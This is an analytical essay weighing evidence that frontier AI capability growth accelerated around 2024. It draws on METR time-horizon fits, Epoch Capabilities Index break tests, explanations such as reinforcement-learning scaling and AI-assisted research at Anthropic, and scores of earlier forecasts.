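Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, replied to the post with what seems to be the only public Bayesian breakpoint fit of METR's data. The fit puts the break in early 2024, when the slope rises from 0.41 to 3.14. When Korenblit combined this trend with a straight one to get the best predictions, the trend with the break received 64% of the weight, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

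A nearly eightfold rise in slope is far larger than other estimates, but it would make sense if the slow period was mostly the months after GPT-4. On TH1.1, the horizon rose only from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024, a doubling time of more than two years.

### A common scale for many benchmarks

Evidence from outside METR comes mainly from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

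score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply scores rise with capability. Because σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's curve, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Ho and colleagues estimated all these quantities together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Those scores fill less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but the fit can compare two models that share no benchmark through other models that were tested on benchmarks from both sets. It does not use release dates or training compute. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The ECI rescales the results to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

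Ho and colleagues tested for a speed-up by fitting a line with one break to the frontier models, estimating the break date from the data. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the estimated break in April 2024 and 0.689 units a year after it. The ratio of the two rates was 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2 they had set for detecting an acceleration.

They also tested the method on simulated data. When every model's rate of progress suddenly doubled and the noise was moderate, the method detected the change within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. When progress did not speed up, the method still detected a speed-up in 38% of trials on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions.

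With that false-alarm rate, an alarm is only limited evidence of a real speed-up. Even if the method never missed one, an alarm would be only 2.6 times as likely with a speed-up as without one, which would raise a 50% prior probability of a speed-up to about 72%. Ho and colleagues recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations for further study, which seems right.

They also found a formula for converting capability to time horizon:

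horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

With this formula, the two slopes correspond to doubling times of 195 days before April 2024 and 100 days after. These are very close to METR's own figures for its long and short windows, but the match is not independent confirmation, because Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to METR's horizons.

The main analysis uses data from 2023 onwards. Adding the sparse earlier data gives a smaller speed-up of about 1.7 times, in mid-2024. Epoch AI's later analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, again finds a break in April 2024, with growth 90% faster afterwards. It also finds a 40% speed-up in METR's horizons in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* uses scores back to December 2021 and estimates that growth in the ECI rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, but warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

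### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

The broadest study is the one Epoch AI published in April 2026. It covers four measures of progress:

- the ECI, with GPT-3.5 added to extend it back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon on TH1.1
- a mathematics index, which combines results from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, a mock version of the AIME competition, and MathArena
- an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine learning code for unusual problems

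Epoch prepared each series in four ways. The first keeps only models that set a record, as METR does. The second keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The other two turn the record series into daily values. One holds the best score flat until the next record, and the other draws a straight line between records, which keeps a burst of frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Epoch's main conclusions were the same with all four.

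It then fitted eight curves to each version:

| Curve | Form, with t in years | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + b·t | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models and another for the rest | a possible jump and a new constant rate |
| Piecewise line | one line, or a line with one break if BIC prefers it | constant, or one change of rate |
| Log-augmented line | a + t·(b + c·ln t) | speeds up slowly |
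| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t² | speeds up steadily |
| Power law | a + b·(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | speeds up |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(c·t) | speeds up in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

For METR's horizons, all the curves below the piecewise line allow the doubling time to keep shrinking.

Epoch compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, predicted the values for later models, and measured the error. Then it added one more observation to the fitted data and repeated the process. The main score, chosen in advance, was the typical error on models released within six months of the end of the fitted data.

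Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models performed best across the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The WeirdML index showed no speed-up, and a single line predicted it best.

This procedure ranks forecasts but, unlike a formal test, doesn't give the probability that a constant trend would have produced such a large advantage by chance. Epoch checked the rankings by dropping each observation, or each tenth of a daily series, in turn. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best. In a series of 20 releases or fewer, beating the winner in one trial is enough. Epoch describes the method as approximate and not a formal statistical test.

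The procedure also can't remove hindsight. Epoch already knew that reasoning models had done well when it chose to give them their own trend line. Before o1 arrived in December 2024, the reasoning models on the ECI frontier came from a single release date, so the data could not support a separate trend for them. There are also few independent tests. The first forecasts started between January 2024 and January 2025, depending on the series, so each series has only two to four full six-month periods that don't overlap.

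Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the split, and Epoch concluded that it couldn't determine a growth rate. Six months is too short to separate such curves. Suppose one forecast has the ECI rising by a steady 14 points a year, and in another the annual rate starts at 14 points and climbs steadily by 4 each year. After six months the forecasts differ by half a point, while Epoch's 90% interval for a single frontier model is usually three to six points wide. After three years they differ by 18 points. The study therefore gives much stronger evidence of a faster recent pace than of any particular future curve.

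The WeirdML result is hard to interpret. Epoch suggests that the benchmark may not show the speed-up because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers have not focused on in training. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. If progress sped up in early 2024, most of the WeirdML data comes from after the change, and a single line would fit well even if progress on WeirdML had sped up too.

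### A break test on the ECI

Epoch AI's published scores are enough for a rough version of the missing test. In its newer frontier data, 18 models set an overall record, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fitting one straight line to their scores leaves a residual sum of squares of 167. Fitting two separate lines reduces it to 19, with the best split between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and o1-mini in September 2024. The slope is about 2 points a year before the split and 14 after.

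The F statistic is 53. The series can be split in 13 places with at least three models on each side, and the p-value is still below one in 100,000 after multiplying by 13 to account for this. If the errors are independent, a constant rate since GPT-4 is not a serious possibility.

Almost all of that evidence depends on GPT-4. Without it, F falls to 7 and the corrected p-value rises to about 0.1, because the remaining record starts in February 2024 and includes hardly any of the slow period. But an error in GPT-4's score is unlikely to explain the evidence. Extending the line through the other 17 models back to March 2023 gives a score of 112, while GPT-4 scored 126, with a 90% interval of 121 to 130. GPT-3.5, at 119 in Epoch's earlier data, is also far above the extended line.

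The evidence for a change in the growth rate is weaker if one model's deviation from the trend carries over to the next, as in a random walk. GPT-4 might then have been an unusually large leap that competitors took a year to match, with no lasting change in the underlying rate. A test on the growth between consecutive records, which allows for this, finds the largest difference between earlier and later growth at Claude 3 Opus, in February 2024. The p-value is 0.01 if that date was fixed in advance, but could be as high as 0.16 after correcting for the 16 dates searched. The correction is conservative, but the evidence is no longer overwhelming.

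Estimates of the break date also differ partly because some fits require the two lines to meet and others don't. The break falls between June and September 2024 with separate lines, but around February 2024 if the lines must join. A joined line cannot jump when o1-mini arrives, so it has to start climbing earlier to reach the later scores. The separate lines fit better, with a residual sum of squares of 19, compared with 31 for the joined lines.

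### Progress on other kinds of task

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. This required some estimate of how long each question takes people, and public scores for many models. Where a benchmark reported only an overall score, METR assumed that success fell with task length at the average rate seen in its own task suite, then solved for the horizon that would produce the reported score.

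| Domain | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics and science questions | roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | – | about 20 months |

METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential. It left video understanding out of the main comparison because a video's length barely predicted how hard its questions were. On one benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

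These results make it less likely that the fast doubling times are specific to METR's software tasks. They are weaker evidence about whether there was a break, because METR did not test for one and many of the series are too short to show a slower rate before 2024. The doubling times are also approximate. For example, METR estimated the human times for the mock AIME from the exam's length, assuming that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. On the science benchmark, the approximate method overstated the growth rate because the best models' success depended less on task length than the method assumed.

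*BRIDGE* (2026) found a slower rate, with horizons doubling about every six months. This is closer to METR's full-record figure than to its recent ones. *BRIDGE* estimates the difficulty of tasks from AI models' results on several benchmarks, then uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into hours and minutes. Since the six-month figure is an average, the trend could still contain a break.

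### When the break came

Another estimate for METR's horizons comes from *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, which dates the faster trend to February or March 2024. The published estimates compare as follows:

| Analysis | Series | Break | Later pace ÷ earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | benchmark scale since 2023 | April 2024 | 1.95 |
| Ho and colleagues | the same scale with earlier models | mid-2024 | 1.7 |
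| Epoch AI | ECI since December 2021 | April 2024 | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI | METR horizons | October 2024 | 1.4 |
| *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* | METR horizons | February or March 2024 | – |
| Korenblit | METR horizons | early 2024 | 7.7 |
| Epoch AI | ECI, METR horizons and mathematics | first reasoning models, September 2024 | 2 to 3 |

Unlike the other dates, the last one comes from Epoch dividing the models by type rather than searching for a date. The estimated dates for METR's horizons alone span about eight months, so the evidence doesn't support anything more precise than "2024".

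The ECI scores favour the earlier part of that range. Epoch AI reports that reasoning models have advanced by 14 points a year and other models by 6, but the 6 is an average of two very different periods. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by only 0.3 points in almost a year, from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, and then by 11 points over the following year, to GPT-4.5. Non-reasoning models were therefore already improving quickly before o1-mini came out. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* makes the same observation about METR's data, where several models without built-in reasoning lie on the faster trend.

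This is some evidence against the different model of METR's data proposed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). The paper proposes that gains from larger base models levelled off after 2023 and that reasoning has kept overall growth going since, so exponential progress would end without new breakthroughs. The 11-point rise doesn't refute this, because it could come from better training after the base model was built, but the data show no general stall among models without reasoning.

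### How independent the series are

Three series sped up in the same year, but they are not three separate pieces of evidence, because the ECI and the mathematics index overlap heavily. Both include MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and the mock AIME, which Epoch runs itself on many of the same models. These three benchmarks probably influence the ECI more than three out of 38 would suggest. If mathematics alone had sped up, both series would show it. METR's cross-domain study is not fully separate either, since it reuses Epoch's data for several benchmarks.

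WeirdML is also part of the ECI. It shows no visible speed-up, although the index as a whole clearly does, which suggests that the break is uneven across tasks. Epoch warns that the speed-up may be smaller outside programming and mathematics, two fields where computers can check answers and developers have worked hard to improve performance.

Ho and colleagues tested part of this concern by comparing models' estimated capabilities on benchmarks that major developers report with those on benchmarks they don't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a gap that random splits of the benchmarks could easily produce. Even if the whole gap had opened after April 2024, it would explain only about a quarter of the extra progress by the time of GPT-5. The comparison doesn't cover skills that no benchmark measures.

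Epoch AI also revises the ECI over time. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that seven more benchmarks would be added to the index, and according to *Our latest work*, Epoch moved it to a Bayesian model in November. A break estimated from one version of the index may shift in the next.

The ECI and METR's horizons are the most independent pair. None of METR's three task collections is among the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used, and the ECI doesn't use human working times. So neither the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found nor errors in METR's timings can explain the break in the ECI.

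The two series still include many of the same models from the same few companies, so a quiet year after GPT-4 followed by a run of strong releases would make both trends steeper, whether the underlying rate had changed permanently or the timing was partly luck. Their agreement is good evidence that frontier models improved faster after early 2024, at least on coding and mathematics, but much weaker evidence that the faster rate will last.

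## Evidence on why the rate changed

Forecasts depend on why frontier models began to improve faster in 2024. If the cause was a one-off gain, growth should return to the older doubling time of about 196 days once the gain runs out, though from a higher level. If developers adopted a method that keeps delivering gains at the same pace, the recent fit windows, which give doubling times of 89 to 131 days, are the better guide. If AI systems now speed up the research that produces their successors, growth will keep accelerating and every past window will give dates that are too late. More than one of these explanations can be true, since a one-off gain in 2024 could have produced the models that speed up research today.

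### Reinforcement learning as a one-off gain

*METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast pace is temporary. Reinforcement learning (RL) began as a small fraction of training compute, so developers could increase it much faster than their total computing power. They can't do that once RL takes up a large share of the total. The essay estimated that this phase would last "probably not much more than another year" and forecast that growth would slow during 2026, with a full return to seven-month doublings by 2027.

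If total training compute grows 3.5-fold a year and RL compute grows tenfold, an RL share that starts at 5% of the total reaches 14% after one year and 41% after two. It would reach 100% before the end of the third year, and after that RL compute can't grow faster than the total.

According to Epoch AI, labs including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they couldn't sustain their rate of RL scaling. In November 2026, dprkay guessed in *dprkay's Shortform* that RL's share was already so high that doubling it again might be impossible.

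It is less clear whether growth would fall all the way back to the old rate. In the example, RL compute keeps growing, but its growth slows by 46%, from 3.3 doublings a year to 1.8. METR's TH1.1 doubling times imply 1.9 horizon doublings a year over the full record and 4.1 since 2024. If RL accounted for the whole difference and its contribution shrank by 46%, horizons would still double every 118 days. A return to the old 196 days would require RL to become much less productive as it grows, or pretraining to slow down as RL takes its compute. *AI in 2025* predicts something like both. It argues that labs can't afford to scale RL and pretraining together, and that more RL would help less than it did in 2025 because RL is inefficient.

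Whether RL caused the 2024 speed-up is also uncertain. Epoch AI says only that the acceleration "roughly coincides" with reasoning models and a growing focus on RL, and the earliest estimated dates for the break are months before the first reasoning model. *METR Time Horizons* credits Toby Ord with another possible explanation, that models may have improved mainly because developers let them use more computation on each answer. A speed-up from that source would also be temporary, since the cost of each answer can't keep rising faster than budgets.

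Differences between companies are better evidence that RL changed the rate. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, nostalgebraist compared companies' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. An industry-wide cause, such as better chips, should have affected both companies at about the same time, whereas a new training method could easily have reached one of them later. nostalgebraist also describes each company's progress as roughly linear after its rate changed, so if RL was responsible, its benefits hadn't visibly faded.

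### The slowdown predicted for 2026

The essay made this prediction in early 2026, and METR's measurements from that November allow a first check. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in late November 2025. By 20 November 2026, three possible paths from there would have led to these horizons:

| Path | Horizon |
|---|---|
| One doubling every 3.5 months throughout | 56 hours |
| Doublings per month fall evenly to half their starting rate | 31 hours |
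| One doubling every 7 months throughout | 17 hours |

Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, which is closest to the path with a gradual slowdown. This only weakly supports the one-off argument, because the starting horizon comes from TH1.1 and the final one from TH2, and METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. From a start of 170 minutes, the path with no slowdown reaches 30 hours, which matches the measurement just as well.

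The fitted doubling time of 3.6 months does not rule out a slowdown that began in 2026, because the fit includes earlier models. The ECI is more informative. Epoch AI describes its frontier as rising linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, and the records up to June 2026 stay close to that line. So the slowdown had not appeared in the ECI by mid-2026, and the horizon data are too noisy to show whether it had begun. The essay gives 2027 as the deadline for a full return to the old rate, so its prediction could still come true.

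### Compute and algorithms

Growth in computing power is another possible explanation, and forecasters can partly project that growth from spending plans. *METR Time Horizons* cites Whitfill and colleagues' finding that training compute and time horizons have both historically grown about three- to fourfold a year.

The same researchers estimated how much of the horizon growth came from algorithms, meaning better methods rather than more compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses their figure of 0.46, with a range from 0.31 to 0.71, and attributes the rest to compute. If s is the algorithms' share and c is the new growth rate of compute as a fraction of the old one, then

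new doubling time = old doubling time / (s + (1 − s) × c)

This assumes that the two contributions add up on a log scale and that algorithms keep improving at the same rate. With s at 0.46, halving compute growth removes 27% of the growth in horizons. Halving means going from 3.5-fold growth a year to about 1.9-fold, because the formula uses logarithmic rates. Starting from METR's 130.8 days for models since 2023, the results are:

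| Algorithms' share of horizon growth | Doubling time if compute growth halves | Doubling time if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 200 days | 422 days |
| 0.46 | 179 days | 284 days |
| 0.64 | 160 days | 204 days |
| 0.71 | 153 days | 184 days |

At the central estimate, halving compute growth adds 48 days to each doubling, which delays a forecast five doublings away by about eight months. Such a slowdown may come too late to affect many of the forecasts. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that compute scaling will continue for a few more years and become unaffordable after 2030, when it would cost trillions of dollars. The 2023 window puts a one-year horizon in December 2028, before that point, while the 2019 window puts it in July 2030.

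The share of growth not due to compute depends on the fit window, which is why the table includes 0.64. Suppose that this share is 0.46 for the long-run trend, which has a doubling time of 196.5 days, and that compute has kept growing at the same rate. Compute then contributes the same number of doublings a year as before, but total growth is faster, so compute's share falls from 54% to 36% at a doubling time of 130.8 days (leaving 0.64 for other factors) and to 24% at 88.6 days. Tadepalli applies 0.46 directly to the growth rate since 2023, which implies that compute caused more than half of the speed-up. That seems doubtful unless compute growth also sped up, although 0.64 is within Tadepalli's range.

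The table could also understate the effect of slower compute growth. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so slower compute growth would probably slow algorithmic progress as well. Historical shares can't settle this, because compute and algorithms have improved together for the whole period.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. The team reviewed benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not ask to try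 the unreleased models.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

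When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. This wider range is a better guide to the uncertainty than the 95% interval, which, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and ignores the choice of models.

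### The speed-up as a window problem

METR's estimate compares two fit windows, so it has the same weaknesses as the comparisons of time horizons. One is the choice of dividing date, October 2025, which METR's summary does not explain. If METR chose that date because scores seemed to rise faster from then on, the estimate's interval is too narrow, for the same reason that a Chow test gives too many false alarms when the break date was found by searching the data.

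The earlier window may also have been unusually slow. METR lists this among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration, and nostalgebraist's comparison of companies suggests a possible explanation. If Anthropic missed the RL speed-up that OpenAI had in 2024, its slow period lasted a year longer, and the break in late 2025 may be the same speed-up, delayed. In that case, the industry's frontier has doubled its pace only once, and Anthropic's doubling does not count as a second.

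One of METR's own results fits this explanation. The speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understate its progress, or because Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The 1.4 figure is more relevant to forecasts of the frontier, because a frontier model can come from any company. But public time horizons don't show that much acceleration. If growth in AECI corresponds to growth in log horizon, as it roughly does for the ECI, a 1.4-fold speed-up would shorten the 130.8-day doubling time to 93 days. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon, growth at that rate would reach about 78 hours by late November 2026, nearly three times what METR measured for public models. An error in Opus 4.5's horizon, a difference between the task suites, or stronger models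 that companies have not released could explain part of the gap.

Those unreleased models have a large effect on METR's estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.7 in its Haiku 5.5 system card, and that METR got a higher figure because it added new models that the public can't use. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives the codenames of three (Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4), whose training ended between July and October 2026.

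Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, says the public models' scores alone could be explained by a one-time jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by growth at the old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out because their scores continue to pull away from the old trend after the jump. The evidence for distinguishing a level shift from a change in slope is therefore a handful of recent points.

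When dprkay redrew METR's chart, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data well. Delaying the slope change until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview raised the ratio to 1.69. Some of the points for unreleased models may also add less information than they seem to. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each have the same date as a public model, from which dprkay infers that each pair comes from the same pretrained model. The scores within each pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

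Brinsa reports that the assessment dates a model from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. That is sensible for models that were never released, but the same rule has to apply to every model. If only the unreleased models were dated this way, their dates would leave out the wait before release that the other models' dates include, and recent progress would look too fast.

I expect Anthropic's true speed-up to be somewhat below 1.9, since a slow baseline and a jump at Mythos would both inflate the ratio.

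### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means that without its use of AI, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

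The team reached this judgment partly by elimination, as it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The remaining explanations include hiring and better methods that people found without much help. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, dprkay counts two who mentioned hiring, one of whom called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

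Direct measurements of AI's contribution are weak. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October 2026. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticized the company's staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. The review also cited METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

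Code output is easier to count, and Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), the lead author of METR's original horizon paper, argues that under standard economic models this implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Even if Kwa is right, models would not necessarily improve twice as fast, because researchers still have to wait for training runs and some of their extra experiments will fail.

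Interviews suggest a plausible mechanism. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Staff described AI mainly as an assistant, with early signs of more independent work. AI is therefore probably contributing something, but the public evidence for the 80% figure is thin.

### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that the team found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that readers must therefore rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

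Even people who accepted the findings criticized the redactions. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wanted fewer redactions, and endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Brinsa objected that the public learns about internal progress too late to act on it, citing Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

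Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions also prevent outsiders from examining the evidence on causes, which forecasters need most.

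### Whether the feedback would sustain itself

A single increase in speed doesn't establish that more will follow. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

Tadepalli asks whether progress would keep accelerating even if compute and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. In the model,

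dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI technology, R is research output and δ sets the overall pace. When λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The larger β is, the faster new ideas become harder to find. Better AI raises R by doing a larger share of research tasks and by getting more work out of each unit of compute on the tasks it can already do. Acceleration sustains itself only if both the share and the efficiency improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If AI becomes very efficient at some tasks but can't do others, the people doing the remaining tasks limit the pace of research. If it can do more tasks but needs as much compute for each, a fixed supply of compute leaves too little for each task.

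Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of improvement, and both returns must exceed 1 for such an explosion to occur. The return on efficiency is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research staff, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The return on capability is 3.45, based on METR's doubling time since 2023. The 95% intervals for both include values below 1. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion.

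The fit window matters little here. Using the full record's doubling time of 196.5 days instead of 130.8 days lowers the capability return to 2.3, which is still well above 1. Efficiency is weaker than capability in 80% of simulations, and time horizons don't measure efficiency. Faster horizon growth is therefore poor evidence that the feedback will sustain itself. If efficiency improves too slowly, AI assistance could still speed up research for a while, but growth would eventually slow unless companies kept adding compute or people.

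## How forecasts from each window have fared, and how to choose one

Enough time has passed to compare the fit windows with results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, has a TH1.1 horizon of about 60 minutes. On 20 November 2026, 634 days later, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Dividing 634 by a doubling time gives the number of doublings that should have happened in between:

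| Window starts | Doubling time | Doublings | Horizon on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.2 | 9 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 4.8 | 29 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 7.2 | 143 hours |

The 2023 window looks almost perfect, but this is not a true backtest. METR published these rates in January 2026, using models released up to November 2025, so the fits already included data from nine of the 21 months they are used to predict. The task suite also changed from TH1.1 to TH2.

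### Using only the rates available at the time

A fair test of a forecast uses only what the forecaster knew when it was made. The March 2025 forecasts below start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon METR then put at around 50 minutes. The January 2026 forecasts start from Claude Opus 4.5, which had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes and came out 361 days before the November report. The last column gives each forecast's error in doublings, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of two.

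| Rate published | Window starts | Doubling time | Forecast for 20 November 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 | 7 months | 6.6 hours | 2.0 too low |
| March 2025 | 2024 | 5 months | 15 hours | 0.9 too low |
| March 2025 | 2024 | 4 months | 31 hours | 0.2 too high |
| March 2025 | 2024 | 3 months | 103 hours | 1.9 too high |
| January 2026 | 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 0.5 too low |
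| January 2026 | 2023 | 130.8 days | 36 hours | 0.4 too high |
| January 2026 | 2024 | 88.6 days | 90 hours | 1.7 too high |

The short window gave a more accurate forecast than the long one in the first test and a less accurate one in the second. For forecasts made in March 2025, the middle of METR's three-to-five-month range was nearly right, while the seven-month trend was too low by a factor of four. Ten months later, a fit from the same starting year, 2024, gave a doubling time of 88.6 days, and a forecast based on it would have overestimated the horizon by a factor of more than three. Part of that overestimate comes from the new task suite. On the older suite, TH1, the doubling time since 2024 was 108.9 days and Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes, which together give a forecast horizon of 48 hours.

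Noise in the starting horizon doesn't explain why the 88.6-day rate's forecast is too high. Even starting from 170 minutes, the low end of METR's interval for Opus 4.5, that rate gives 48 hours. The rates from the 2019 and 2023 windows can both give 27 hours from a starting point inside that interval, so the second test is evidence against the fastest rate but doesn't show which of the other two is better.

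All seven forecasts are scored against one uncertain number. If the systematic error in human times that ErnestScribbler considered affects TH2 but not TH1.1, it could shift that number by 1.2 doublings relative to the starting horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also reports an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models, which Benjamin Todd, founder of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, made using Anthropic's capability index. Measured against the midpoint of 35 hours, the 2023 window's January forecast would be almost exact and the 2019 window's would be 0.9 doublings too low.

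### Forecasts that people wrote down

Ajeya Cotra's forecast is the easiest to score, because she gave a range and explained where it came from. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, where she later revisited the prediction, that the 2019–2025 trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours and that she had raised this to 24 because growth might have become faster. She therefore based her forecast on the longest window and adjusted it slightly towards the shorter ones.

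The November figure of 27 hours is within 0.2 doublings of her median. If horizons kept doubling every 110 days, they would reach about 35 hours by the end of December, still below her 80th percentile.

By February, however, Cotra had decided that the forecast was much too low. After only a few weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, half her median for the end of the year. She now guessed that the horizon on tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours by year-end, if it could be measured. Going from 12 hours to 100 by 31 December takes 3.1 doublings of about 108 days each, so her new guess combined a doubling time typical of short fit windows with the newest record as its starting point.

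Cotra's revised forecast looks worse than the original. Reaching 100 hours from 27 would take another 1.9 doublings in under six weeks. Cotra had good reasons to revise, including examples of agents writing a browser and a C compiler, but much of the error came from the starting point. Even the 2019 window's slow rate gives 38 hours for the end of 2026 when extrapolated from Opus 4.6.

METR's staff also forecast well. In an informal poll in late 2025, they gave an average probability of 68% that the best horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. Twelve people answered the first question and ten the second. The forecasts were conditional on METR still reporting a comparable measure, which respondents thought about 60% likely.

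The poll's answers imply a doubling time, although it didn't ask for a fit window. Interpolating between the two probabilities on a log scale gives a median of about 22 hours for the end of 2026. The best published horizon at the time was 2 hours 42 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so reaching 22 hours by then would require doubling about every 134 days. Doubling every seven months, the full-record rate, would have given only 10 hours. The staff evidently expected growth well above the full-record rate but below the fastest recent rate.

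A Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The staff scored 0.10 on the first question. They would score 0.08 on the second if the record stays below 32 hours, and 0.50 if it doesn't. At 110 days per doubling, the trend crosses 32 hours in mid-December, so both outcomes are still possible.

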